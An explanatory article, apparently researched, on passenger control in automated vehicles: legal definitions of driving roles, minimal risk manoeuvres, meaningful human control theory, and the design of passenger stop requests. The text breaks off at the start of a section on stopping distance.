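# Passenger control in autonomous vehicles: what it requires and how compliance is checked

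## The people in an automated vehicle and the parts of driving they can control

An automated vehicle can drive itself without a person watching the road. Engineers and lawmakers call the hardware and software that drive it the automated driving system, or ADS. Some private cars have an ADS as a mode that the owner can switch on, while robotaxis carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Passenger control is the power over the vehicle held by a person who is riding in it and has no duty to drive. It may include making the vehicle stop, getting out, reaching someone who can help, changing the destination and, in some vehicles, taking over the driving. The driver of an ordinary car has all of these powers, but when software drives, somebody has to decide which of them the people aboard keep.

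Driverless passenger services were already ordinary transport in parts of the United States by late 2026. In September Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, began opening its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, about 357,000 a week and its highest monthly total in the state, according to California Public Utilities Commission data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Hubbard adds that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives carry no passenger, so mileage is a poor guide to how many people ride. China also has large services, including Baidu's Apollo. The numbers are much smaller by design in the European Union, which has allowed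 driverless vehicles onto the market since 2022 but caps each vehicle type at 1,500 registrations a year (European Commission, 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*). That regulation prepares the end of the cap only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself.

Suppose a man is riding home in the back of a robotaxi. The car turns into a street where a crowd has spilled off the pavement, slows to walking pace and keeps edging forward. The man thinks the car should not be there, although no sensor has failed and it has hit nobody. He has no brake pedal within reach. Depending on the service, he may be able to press a button to request that the car pull over, speak to a support agent, enter a different destination, or open the door once the car has stopped. How much these options help depends largely on which part of the driving he wants to change.

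### Three layers of driving

Engineers divide driving into three layers. The strategic layer is the choice of where to go and when, including any stops. The tactical layer covers decisions about the next few seconds, such as which lane to use, whether to overtake, and whether a gap in traffic is large enough. The operational layer is the continuous work of steering and braking, with corrections every few milliseconds. In the robotaxi, taking a different street home would be a strategic change, passing the crowd on the left would be a tactical one, and braking for someone who steps off the kerb would be an operational one.

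The time scales come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), under which EU authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The original text defined operational functions by a time constant of milliseconds and tactical functions by one of seconds. The amendment that took effect in March 2026 replaced both definitions and dropped the time constants. An operational function is now, roughly, the capability to control the vehicle's motion in real time through very small changes in steering, braking and acceleration, including immediate reactions to avoid a crash. A tactical function is the capability to perceive the surroundings and to plan, decide on and carry out manoeuvres. The regulation lists "choosing the proper speed" among the tactical functions, so even a passenger who only wants the car to go more slowly is asking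 for a change in the system's part of the driving.

The part of driving that an automated driving system (ADS) performs is legally called the dynamic driving task. The European Commission defines it as all the real-time operational and tactical functions needed to operate the vehicle, and expressly excludes strategic functions such as trip scheduling and the selection of destinations and waypoints. An ADS is hardware and software that can perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis within stated conditions. A vehicle can therefore be fully automated in law even if a person chooses every destination. The UN's draft global regulation, which a working party adopted in January 2026, divides the work in the same way. An active ADS performs all the tactical and operational functions, according to Connected Automated Driving's summary of the draft, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global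 Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*.

The definition excludes the choice of destination from the software's task but does not assign it to anyone else, so it does not give the passenger a right to choose. A robotaxi company can refuse an address, and a shuttle on a fixed route offers no choice beyond getting on and off.

A passenger's wishes can also involve more than one layer of driving. When a robotaxi passenger asks the car to pull over, the wish to end the trip is strategic, finding a gap at the kerb is tactical, and braking is operational. The ADS must therefore carry out most of the request, and it may stop later or further on than the passenger wants.

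### Drivers, fallback users and passengers

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts vehicle automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. Two boundaries between these levels matter most for the people in the vehicle.

Up to level 2, a human drives. The car may steer and brake by itself for long stretches, but the driver must watch the road throughout and correct the system when it makes a mistake. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers these systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. It comes from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the negotiation of international vehicle rules. At level 3, the ADS performs the whole dynamic driving task. The person in the driver's seat, called the fallback user, may look away from the road but must take over when the system signals them to. From level 4 upwards, the ADS can bring the vehicle to a stop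 without help, so no one aboard has to be awake, sober or able to drive. Everyone in an unstaffed robotaxi is a passenger. Level 5 differs from level 4 only in having no limits on where and when the system works.

A person's role can change during a single trip, because it describes what they are doing at a given moment, while the level describes the system. EU law allows for this with the dual mode vehicle, which has a driver's seat and can be driven by either a driver or the ADS. The European Commission allows these vehicles to switch modes only at standstill. Someone behind the wheel in automated mode is therefore a passenger for as long as the vehicle is moving, even if they have a licence and a clear view of the road.

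Uncertainty about one's role is a risk, because a person who believes he is a passenger will not be ready to take over. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, calls for the role of driver or fallback user to be transparent and the same across regulatory frameworks. It also argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. The federation speaks for motorists, who would bear that responsibility, but its case for clear roles holds regardless. The UN rules also cover vehicles that can operate with no fallback user, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT.

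### Operators on board and at a distance

Two other people may have power over an automated vehicle without driving it. EU law calls them the on-board operator, who is inside the vehicle, and the remote intervention operator, who is outside it. The manufacturer decides whether its safety concept needs either of them.

The European Commission allows the on-board operator to activate, restart or deactivate the ADS, and to request an emergency stop of the kind described below. While the vehicle is stationary, the operator may confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes. After an emergency stop, the operator may have the ADS move the vehicle at no more than 6 km/h to a better place nearby. The operator may also change the itinerary or the stopping points, and help the passengers. In all these situations the ADS keeps performing the driving task and the operator does not drive. The power to deactivate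 the ADS seems slightly inconsistent with that condition; presumably it applies when the vehicle is at rest. The remote intervention operator may do the same things from a distance, provided it is safe, and may not drive either.

Being a passenger does not by itself give someone any of these powers. If an attendant sat next to the man in the robotaxi, both would see the same crowd, but only the attendant could count on having a recognised way to stop the car.

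A remote operator's powers vary with the country and the service. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) compares the European rules on what happens after a vehicle has come to an emergency stop. Under the German and Swiss rules, the remote operator checks manoeuvres that the ADS proposes and accepts one of them. German law also provides for the operator to suggest an alternative. The paper's own list of the operator's tasks includes switching off the ADS and taking over control of the vehicle, which the EU definition rules out. The UN text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, as the European Commission observed in a proposal for the next version. The proposal asked for separate definitions of remote monitoring, remote assistance and remote intervention. A passenger who presses a help button therefore has no easy way of knowing what the remote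 operator can do.

### Where the system works, and how it stops

Every ADS below level 5 has an operational design domain, the set of conditions its makers designed it for. The domain may be limited to a mapped part of a city, certain types of road, daylight, or snow-free weather. This limits which of a passenger's requests the ADS can carry out. If the man in the robotaxi wants to go to a village outside the mapped area, the ADS cannot take him there, no matter who is entitled to choose the destination.

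If an ADS reaches the edge of its domain or a serious fault occurs during a trip, and no one takes over, the ADS performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. The European Commission defines this as a manoeuvre that aims to minimise risks in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition. The manoeuvre ends in the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

Kröger and Brettin collected nearly thirty reasons for such a manoeuvre, in a list they do not claim is complete. The reasons include sensor faults, lost radio links, flash ice, fog and roadworks with unusual signals. The list also includes violent interventions and incorrect behaviour by occupants, which partly explains why engineers are cautious about passenger controls. A passenger may have a good reason to stop the car, but may also cause trouble.

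The manoeuvre cannot guarantee safety, although the EU definition uses the word "safe". Kröger and Brettin stress that the minimal risk condition is the least risky state available in the circumstances. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) draws on a taxonomy by Stolte and colleagues, who distinguish the minimal risk condition from a safe state because the remaining risk may still exceed what is acceptable. A car stopped on the hard shoulder of a motorway at night may well be in its minimal risk condition, but a passenger who opens the door on the side facing traffic is in great danger.

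Standards also differ on who or what brings about the condition. According to the same paper, SAE J3016 assigns this to a user or the automated driving system (ADS), ISO/TR 4804 treats the manoeuvre as a capability of the system, and ISO 21448 doesn't specify. The difference matters in practice in a level 3 car because the fallback user can drive to the roadside, whereas in a robotaxi only the ADS can do so.

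UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the UN rules were approved in June 2026, but they are not yet in force as a binding regulation, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026). The rules use a different term, "mitigated risk condition". As late as 12 May 2026, a draft amendment proposed replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one annex table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle regulations. "Mitigated" implies that the risk is lower than it was, but not that it is as low as it could be. In *ADS* (2026), an April proposal on the reporting rules, SAE said that the UN text did not define an unsafe stop location and did not require manufacturers to report when a vehicle reached a mitigated risk condition in one.

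Under the EU rules that Kröger and Brettin cite, a fully automated vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition and drive on only after the ADS, through self-checks, or an operator has confirmed that the cause is gone. The passenger has no part in this, so if the robotaxi stops by itself in the middle of the crowd, the man cannot make it drive on, even if he can clearly see a way through.

### Five kinds of control

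People still have five kinds of control over an automated trip. They can stop the vehicle, which a passenger does with a stop request, a command to end or interrupt the trip immediately or at the next suitable place. They can leave the vehicle or call for help. Someone with access to manual controls can take over the driving through deactivation, the procedure in which the ADS hands the driving to a human. A person can also direct the trip by choosing the destination, stops or route. Finally, designers, service companies and regulators have indirect control because they decide in advance how the vehicle will behave and what the others can do. The table shows how these kinds of control are usually divided, using the EU's legal definitions of the two operators.

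| Role | Stopping | Leaving or calling for help | Taking over the driving | Directing the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver | Brakes at any time | Yes, after stopping | Already responsible for the driving | Yes |
| Fallback user | By taking over and braking | Yes, after a stop | When the ADS asks, or by deactivating it | Yes |
| Passenger | By stop request, if the vehicle offers one | After a stop, or through a call button or app | Only with manual controls; in EU dual mode vehicles, only at standstill | Within what the service accepts |
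| On-board operator | Asks the ADS for a minimal risk manoeuvre | Helps the passengers | No; the ADS keeps driving | Can change itinerary and stops |
| Remote intervention operator | Same request, from outside | Helps from outside | No; the ADS keeps driving | Same, from outside |
| Designers, service companies, regulators (indirect control) | Set how a stop request works | Set how doors and call buttons work | Decide whether manual controls exist | Set the area and the permitted stops |

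The passenger's row has the most conditions, and nearly all of them depend on choices in the bottom row. Philosophers who write about meaningful human control judge such arrangements by whether the system responds to the relevant human reasons and whether its behaviour can be traced to people who can answer for it. By these criteria, a passenger in the back seat may have some control over the car even without touching anything, provided that the people who designed and approved it foresaw a street full of pedestrians and a passenger who wanted to get out.

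## What makes human control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a debate about weapons. From about 2013, diplomats, campaigners and scholars argued over machines that, once launched, could select and attack targets without further human intervention. Article 36, a campaign group, proposed that humans rather than computers should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. The principle was popular, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, pointed out that nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant, so engineers couldn't design for it and lawmakers couldn't write rules from it.

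Meaningful human control requires more than placing a person somewhere in the chain of decisions. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, such a person has limited knowledge of the situation and very little time, and tends to accept whatever the machine proposes. The United States made a similar point in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, stating that an operator who only presses a button by reflex to approve strikes the weapon recommends exercises little judgement over the use of force (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*).

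Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, wanted a theory that would also cover self-driving cars. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility. On that account, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic man who sees that he should go outside to help a stranger but can't make himself do it fails the first condition, and a brainwashed man fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied both conditions to whole chains of people and machines, calling responsiveness to reasons "tracking" and ownership "tracing".

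### Tracking

A system satisfies the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The system here includes the vehicle, the people who design and run it, the road and the traffic rules. Kozlovski (2025) notes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that reasons include goals, plans, norms, intentions and values.

Tracking concerns what the system would do if circumstances were different, an idea that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. They illustrate it with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It sorted new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf. A good record is therefore weak evidence of tracking. A car that has never hit a cyclist might be responding only to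 the bright jackets cyclists wear in the city where its makers tested it.

Suppose a woman is riding in a robotaxi to a railway station and is short of time. Her car is behind a cyclist riding at 18 km/h, on a street that has a 30 km/h speed limit and stays narrow for another 600 metres. Covering that distance behind the cyclist would take two minutes. At the speed limit it would take 72 seconds, so overtaking would save her at most 48 seconds.

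Several people have reasons that are relevant to what the car should do. The passenger wants to catch her train, but she also wants to arrive unhurt. Kozlovski gives the similar example of a passenger who is hurrying home to watch football but still wouldn't want the car to take sharp turns at high speed. The cyclist wants room, and he never agreed to take part in an automated journey. Lawmakers chose the speed limit partly to protect people like him. The company that runs the service wants short trips and no collisions.

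Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons the system must track, and require only that they be human reasons. A vehicle can disregard its user's wishes and still be under meaningful human control if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of others, such as its designers or legislators. In this example, the speed limit and the cyclist's safety should determine how fast the car may go and how much room it must leave, and the passenger's hurry should count only within those bounds.

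Changing the facts one at a time shows whether the car tracks these reasons. If the cyclist turns off, the car should speed up to 30 km/h. If the street widens enough to leave him ample room, it should overtake, because the passenger's hurry no longer puts him at risk. If the passenger is about to miss a flight instead of a train, the car should still need the same gap to overtake. If the cyclist is a wobbling child, the car should stay further back. A car that got only some of these cases right would not be tracking the reasons, just as the software that looked for snow was not.

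*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022), from the Delft group, describes a small mathematical model of a highly automated vehicle that gradually learns to overtake a cyclist on an urban road. The model optimises for traffic safety and timely arrival, and covers only the variables that the researchers could put into equations. They left out, for example, how a society's values affect the level of risk it accepts, because describing that would be a massive undertaking. The model demonstrates that engineers can build human reasons into a driving strategy, but people still have to decide how much safety should count against punctuality.

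The human reasons a system tracks can also be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and call meaningful human control necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

### Tracing and the responsibility gap

Suppose the car overtakes and its mirror knocks the cyclist off his bicycle. He will want to know who is responsible, and perhaps nobody is. Andreas Matthias described this problem in 2004 and called it the responsibility gap. We can fairly blame people only for what they could to some extent predict and control, and machines that learn make both harder. Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the purpose of the concept of meaningful human control is to specify the kind of control that avoids such gaps.

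Santoni de Sio and colleagues distinguish four responsibility gaps. A culpability gap exists if nobody can fairly be blamed for the collision. A moral accountability gap exists if nobody involved can understand and explain to the cyclist why the car pulled out. A public accountability gap exists if no official can explain to a court or a parliament how a system in their charge behaved. An active responsibility gap arises earlier, when the people who should have prevented the collision don't know they have that duty or can't carry it out.

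The tracing condition is meant to close these gaps. It requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for what it does. The name comes from how we assign blame. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to several people, using the example of an airline pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. Before flying, the pilot should check that the cockpit will let him do what he may have to do. If he could have checked and didn't, a later collision may trace back to him. But he also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if they failed to do their part, responsibility shifts to them. Users in general have the same duty to check, and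 designers have a duty to make checking possible.

A robotaxi passenger can't inspect the sensors or find out how the software treats cyclists, so responsibility for the collision falls mainly on the people who designed the car or approved its release. They might include an engineer who set the minimum passing distance knowing that the sensors sometimes underestimate the width of a bicycle, or a manager who knew the same thing and approved the release. The passenger's hurry contributed to the collision only if somebody designed the car to accept smaller gaps for passengers in a hurry, and in that case the designer is more responsible than she is.

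The case is harder if the car learned to overtake from data and nobody foresaw this particular manoeuvre. Fischer and Ravizza's account offers some help, because it covers people who knowingly hand a decision to an unpredictable process. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result. A manager who releases a learning system, knowing it may behave unpredictably, is in much the same position. If the manager could not have known about that risk, there may be a real gap in culpability.

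To assess tracing in practice, the Delft group uses a scoring table, which Santoni de Sio and colleagues call an evaluation cascade. Assessors give each person involved a score on a six-point scale for four aspects: operational control of the vehicle, human involvement, ability to understand and use the system, and ability to understand one's moral responsibility for it. They take the highest score that anyone achieves on each aspect, and no aspect may then count for more than the one before it. The result is the lowest of the four best scores:

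final score = min(control, involvement, understanding, responsibility)

For a car that either a human or the software could drive, the scores were 5, 4, 2 and 2, so the result was 2 out of 5. The low scores were for how well people understood the way the system works in practice and their own responsibility for it. The ratings are subjective. Another weakness is that the calculation takes the best score on each aspect separately, so an engineer who understands the car perfectly and a driver who fully accepts responsibility would together earn full marks, even though tracing requires both qualities in the same person.

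### Ordering reasons by their distance from the steering

The tracking condition covers many kinds of reasons, so it needs a way to sort them. Two members of the Delft group, Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio, proposed a scale, summarised by Santoni de Sio and colleagues, that orders reasons by how close they are to the vehicle's behaviour. Simple intentions, such as braking now or steering left, are the closest and usually belong to a driver. Plans, such as getting to the station, are further away. The norms and values of lawmakers and society are the furthest away, being more complex and further removed in time. The scale resembles the division of driving into operational, tactical and strategic layers, but it also includes the reasons of people who are far from the car.

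Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also sketched a procedure, set out by Kozlovski, for using the scale. The vehicle follows the nearest reason that doesn't conflict with a more distant one. In their example, a woman called Lucy chooses to drive her automated car herself, and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car intervenes, because her wish to steer now conflicts with the more distant reason of safety.

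A robotaxi passenger has few immediate reasons, since she isn't steering or braking. Her wish to catch a train is a plan, which falls between immediate and distant reasons. If she asks the car to go faster, the speed limit takes priority because it is the more distant reason. If she asks it to stop at once in the fast lane of a motorway, the car should continue to a safer place, because her request conflicts with her more distant aim of staying alive.

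The procedure works less well in other cases, because distance on the scale measures time and complexity, not importance. A company's plan to keep its fleet busy is further from the steering than a frightened passenger's wish to get out. Applied literally, the procedure would put the company's plan first, which hardly anyone would accept. Designers therefore also have to decide which distant reasons may override a passenger. Santoni de Sio and colleagues make a similar point about tracking in general. They say it is mostly up to society to decide which people and reasons a system should respond to, and that nobody can standardise the answer once and for all.

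### Four properties, applied to a passenger

Tracking and tracing are rather abstract for someone building a car. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) derives four properties from them that are more concrete. Its example is a car whose driver must supervise it, but each property also applies to a passenger.

A **moral operational design domain** extends the operational design domain from where the vehicle can work to where and how it ought to work, given reasons such as avoiding accidents, saving time and giving older people more independence. The designers of the robotaxi that edged into the crowd should have decided beforehand whether it ought to do that, and its passengers should be able to find out what the designers decided.

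**Compatible representations.** People and software need compatible representations of the situation, including who is in control. A passenger needs to know whether "stop" means here or at the next suitable place. The software must not be designed on the assumption that she is watching the road.

**Ability and authority that match responsibility.** Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues, which amounts to two inequalities:

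ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and should be responsible only for what they have authority over. A passenger without a steering wheel or any view of the car's sensor data has very little control over the driving, so she should bear very little responsibility for it. Terms of service that required her to supervise the ride would break this rule and put her in what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for something they could not control.

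**Links between the vehicle's actions and human decisions.** The forward link requires people who make morally significant decisions to know at the time that they are responsible for them. The backward link requires that investigators can readily identify the decisions that led to any outcome. After the collision with the cyclist, they would need records of who chose the passing distance, who approved the software and, if the passenger pressed a button, when she pressed it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this may demand more than the original tracing condition.

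They consider all four properties necessary but don't claim they are sufficient. Each is also a matter of degree. How much is enough depends on the case, and manufacturers don't yet have a published threshold to consult.

### Buttons without control, and control without buttons

Suppose the robotaxi has a large red stop button. If the passenger sees the car moving towards the cyclist, she has perhaps a second or two to decide whether to press it. She doesn't know whether the car has detected him or is about to steer around him. If she presses the button, the car might brake in time, or it might stop alongside him and leave him squeezed against the kerb.

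A passenger with a button that might prevent a collision can affect what happens, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that this isn't enough for meaningful control. She lacks such control if she has too little information or too few options, or if she isn't in a position to understand what the system can do. The button may still be worth having, since it might save a cyclist. But the button doesn't make her answerable for a collision if she fails to press it, and a company couldn't cite it as proof that a human was in control.

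Conversely, a robotaxi that gives its passenger no influence over the driving can satisfy both conditions if it responds properly to cyclists, speed limits and her interest in arriving safely, and if people who understand it answer for what it does. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe meaningful human control as a relationship that preserves responsibility even when no operator has direct control over the machine. More automation may even improve tracking, as it did when Lucy's car detected what she had missed.

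Regulators have used both direct and indirect forms of human control. Firlej and Taeihagh drew this distinction in a study of American policy on autonomous weapons and vehicles, mostly from 2012 to 2018. In direct control, a person operates the system or can override it, while indirect control works through the system's design.

| Type of control | Who operates | Who can intervene | Main requirements |
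|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: human in the loop | A human | A human | A qualified operator who is active throughout |
| Direct: human on the loop | The system | A human | A qualified operator and a manual override |
| Direct: remote control | The system or a human | A human | A qualified remote operator, a two-way link and monitoring |
| Indirect: control by design | The system | The system or a human | Testing, compliance with the law and data recording |
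| Indirect: control by "ethical code" | The system | The system | The same, plus ethical guidelines for developers |

The state rules in their survey, now historical, show how quickly one type can give way to another. Illinois and Connecticut required a licensed driver who was ready to take over, California accepted a remote operator instead, and Florida removed the requirement for a human driver in the vehicle. Firlej and Taeihagh found that the states cared mainly about safety and treated the human driver as a temporary backup. The ethical code for crashes that the vehicle cannot avoid was barely developed.

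Passengers don't fit anywhere in the table, because all three types of direct control require a qualified operator and a robotaxi passenger needs no qualifications. A passenger with a stop button can intervene like a human on the loop, but she doesn't have the training or the duty to supervise. Rules written for operators therefore can't be extended to passengers without changes.

### Objections

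Critics complain that the tracking condition doesn't settle whose reasons should take priority. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven largely concede this. They accept that people who agree on the condition can still disagree about which norms a vehicle should follow, and they regard that as a moral and political question that a definition can't answer. But to meet the condition, designers must state whose reasons they chose, which opens the choice to criticism.

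Kozlovski takes the complaint further, arguing that even when everyone agrees on the relevant reasons, those reasons may not single out one best action. He borrows Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Kozlovski argues that the existing proposals don't deal with such cases. Veluwenkamp would have systems track only normative reasons, meaning good reasons for acting rather than whatever motivates someone, but good reasons can also leave a choice open. A moral design domain excludes some reasons, but the rest can still conflict. The scale of distance would help if each reason had a numerical value, but that assumes a common measure for things like comfort and fairness.

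Kozlovski leaves the solution to later research, though he discusses one idea that suits passengers well. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that when reasons don't settle a choice, a person can create a new reason for one option by committing to it. If a quick route and a scenic one are both lawful and safe, the car doesn't need to work out which is better, because it can ask the passenger. This works only when the choice is hers to make. She can't commit the cyclist to a narrower gap, so somebody has to set the margin for passing him in advance and defend it, even if the reasons would have allowed a slightly different one.

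A second worry is that tracing may spread responsibility across so many people that nobody bears it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call this the problem of many hands, and add a problem of many things, since sensors, processors and several pieces of software may all contribute to one outcome. After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018, those who might have been responsible included the vehicle's designers, the software engineers, the test driver, the legislators who had allowed such tests, and Uber itself. According to Kozlovski, picking one of them isn't enough to satisfy the tracing condition, because the responsible person must have suitable training and the system must make it technically possible for them to act.

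Responsibility therefore needs to be arranged before anything goes wrong. Records of decisions help, but they aren't enough. On its own, the tracing condition could be met by one engineer at a supplier who understands the danger and feels responsible but has no power to delay the release. The requirement that authority match responsibility rules this out. In practice, it would mean naming someone who understands the system well enough to judge it and can keep it off the road. This may not close every gap in culpability, since a collision can result from many small decisions that were each reasonable. But there would at least be someone who could explain the collision to the cyclist and whose job was to prevent it.

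The most important objection for passengers is that they may have no control if it lies with designers, companies and regulators. The theory allows this. For example, a robotaxi could have no stop request and keep its doors locked until it reaches its destination, even though it obeys every traffic law and its engineers understand it and accept responsibility for it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that a system can be under meaningful control with respect to some people and still produce results society finds unacceptable. The Delft project concentrated on safety and responsibility, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues say they did not specifically address how institutions should put the framework into practice.

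A defender can rightly reply that tracking covers all the relevant reasons, including a rider's wish to get out. But the vehicle can respond only to reasons it has information about. Designers can foresee that cyclists need room and that passengers want to arrive unhurt, but not that a particular passenger will feel sick after ten minutes, or will recognise the man waiting at her destination and be afraid of him. Sensors are unlikely to detect either, so she needs a way to tell the vehicle or the people who run it. A stop button suits this purpose much better than it suited the emergency with the cyclist, because she doesn't have to understand the software to know that she wants to get out.

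## Stopping the vehicle at a passenger's request

A car that treats all stop requests the same way will serve some passengers badly. A passenger who feels sick would be glad to stop on a quiet side street within the next minute or two, but one who sees smoke rising from under a seat wants to stop now, even if the car blocks a lane.

### Ordinary stops and emergency stops

A passenger may want to leave the car in a hurry because she has an attack of claustrophobia, feels threatened by someone else in the car, or needs to escape a fire. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, gives these examples in *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle* (2022), a post on his blog Safe Autonomy. He doubts that anyone could list every such reason, and thinks that weighing them all in advance is intractable. If he is right, designers can't rely on the software to judge whether a passenger's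 reason is good enough, and have to decide what the car does when she asks to get out.

In *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019), the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, an industry group, gives two pages of recommendations for emergency stops in driverless cars that carry paying passengers. Its examples of emergencies are a fire in the cabin, a threat of violence between passengers, and an outside danger such as an earthquake or a collapsing bridge. Passengers decide for themselves whether they are in an emergency, but the consortium presumes that any other use of the emergency stop is misuse or abuse, so a passenger who feels sick isn't supposed to use it. She needs a separate, ordinary way to ask the car to pull over, because with only an emergency button she will either press it and hold up traffic or be sick in the car.

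When the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) returned to the subject a year later, it observed that the industry had not agreed on how to balance a passenger's power to intervene against the risk of unexpected results in moving traffic (AVSC, 2020). It recommended that every fleet vehicle at SAE level 4 or 5 have an emergency stop function, an emergency call function, or both. This is weaker than the recommendation in the 2019 document, which was for a stop feature in every such ride-hailing car. A company can follow the 2020 recommendation by providing only a call button, in which case passengers would have to persuade somebody else to stop the car.

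ANSI, the American standards institute, also says in its notice of the AVSC document that emergency functions should be noticeably different from ordinary interruptions such as a change of route. It quotes AVSC's executive director, Edward Straub, who compares the passenger to someone in a lift. People in a lift don't control it, but they know they can stop it and call for help. The comparison shows why a passenger needs no driving skill to have such a button. Unlike a lift in its own shaft, however, a car stopped on the road can be hit by other vehicles.

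### From the passenger's hand to the driving software

Passengers can request a stop by physical button, touchscreen, app or voice, and each method has limitations. A passenger can find a button by touch when the cabin is dark or full of smoke, but someone strapped into a wheelchair on the other side can't reach a single button above one seat. A touchscreen has room for both kinds of stop and for several languages, but it can freeze, and it is hard to use with unsteady fingers if the stop command is two menus down. Passengers can't use an app when the phone's battery is flat, or when the person who booked the ride isn't aboard. Voice commands help people who can't reach anything, but the system has to pick out the command over shouting or coughing, and it shouldn't brake when a father tells his children to "stop it."

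The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium recommends that the emergency feature be reasonably accessible and always available. Developers may add other methods, but only alongside that feature. The consortium also asks developers to consider passengers whose disabilities may keep them from operating it. Designers would be safest assuming that every occupied seat needs at least one input that works without a phone, a network connection or good eyesight.

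Next, the car has to register the request and pass it to the automated driving system (ADS). A broken wire or a software fault can prevent this. The car keeps driving whether it is looking for a place to stop or never received the command, so the passenger can't tell which has happened. The consortium therefore recommends immediate feedback. The car can start to slow down, which the passenger can feel, or announce that it is about to stop. Slowing down is better evidence because it proves that the request has reached the brakes, while a recorded voice may prove only that the cabin's computer has registered the button press. Prompt feedback also discourages people from pressing again, which matters if a second press cancels the first.

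Some designers will want a confirmation step, such as a question on the screen, to catch accidental requests, such as when a child or a bag bumps the control. For an ordinary request to pull over, a few seconds' delay does no harm. In an emergency, however, the passenger may never see the question, and the car keeps moving while it waits for an answer. Designers can avoid most of this delay by having the car start braking immediately and then offer the passenger a chance to cancel.

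The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium left open whether passengers should be able to cancel an emergency stop once it has begun, and suggested research into the remaining risk to them and to other road users. If a passenger changes her mind when the car has already slowed to 20 km/h in a fast lane, accelerating again may be safer or more dangerous than stopping there, depending on the traffic behind. The ADS can detect that traffic and she probably can't see it, so it seems sensible to treat her cancellation as a second request, which the ADS carries out when it is safe.

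### Choosing the place

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's first recommendation on the manoeuvre is that, after an emergency request, the car should look for a stopping place that is immediately available and keeps both risk and disruption low, if possible outside any active lane of traffic. If there is no such place, the car should make a controlled stop in its current lane, which the consortium calls a stop-in-path. Unlike a handbrake, the button leaves the ADS watching its surroundings and driving the car until it stops. If a cyclist is alongside, the ADS can finish passing or drop back before stopping, so the passenger doesn't need to know where the cyclist is when pressing the button.

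The weak point in this procedure is the phrase "immediately available", which the consortium doesn't quantify. A car travelling at 50 km/h with an empty lay-by 150 metres ahead needs about 12 seconds to drive there and stop, but only three to four seconds to make a firm stop in its lane. The lay-by is better for the sick passenger. It probably isn't if there is smoke in the cabin, and a passenger whose companion has a knife would no doubt also prefer to stop in the lane. If the car's only information is that someone has pressed the red button, it can't distinguish these cases and needs a default. A designer who takes the word "emergency" seriously would set a short limit on the search for a stopping place, after which the car stops where it is.

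Ordinary requests to stop also need a limit on time or distance. Without one, a car that is required to stop "at the next suitable place" could continue all the way to its original destination. For example, the first lay-by on its map may be full of lorries and the next closed for repairs. The car should at least tell the passenger where it plans to stop and roughly when, so that she can repeat the request as an emergency if she can't wait.

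A stopping place may also suit the traffic but not the passenger. Koopman mentions a bridge with no provision for pedestrians, where someone might ask to get out specifically to reach a place that is off limits. The passenger who is afraid of the man waiting at her destination would not be helped by a car that stops beside him. The ADS can detect a free kerb with its sensors, but only the passenger knows whether she wants to get out there.

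### How far the car travels before it stops

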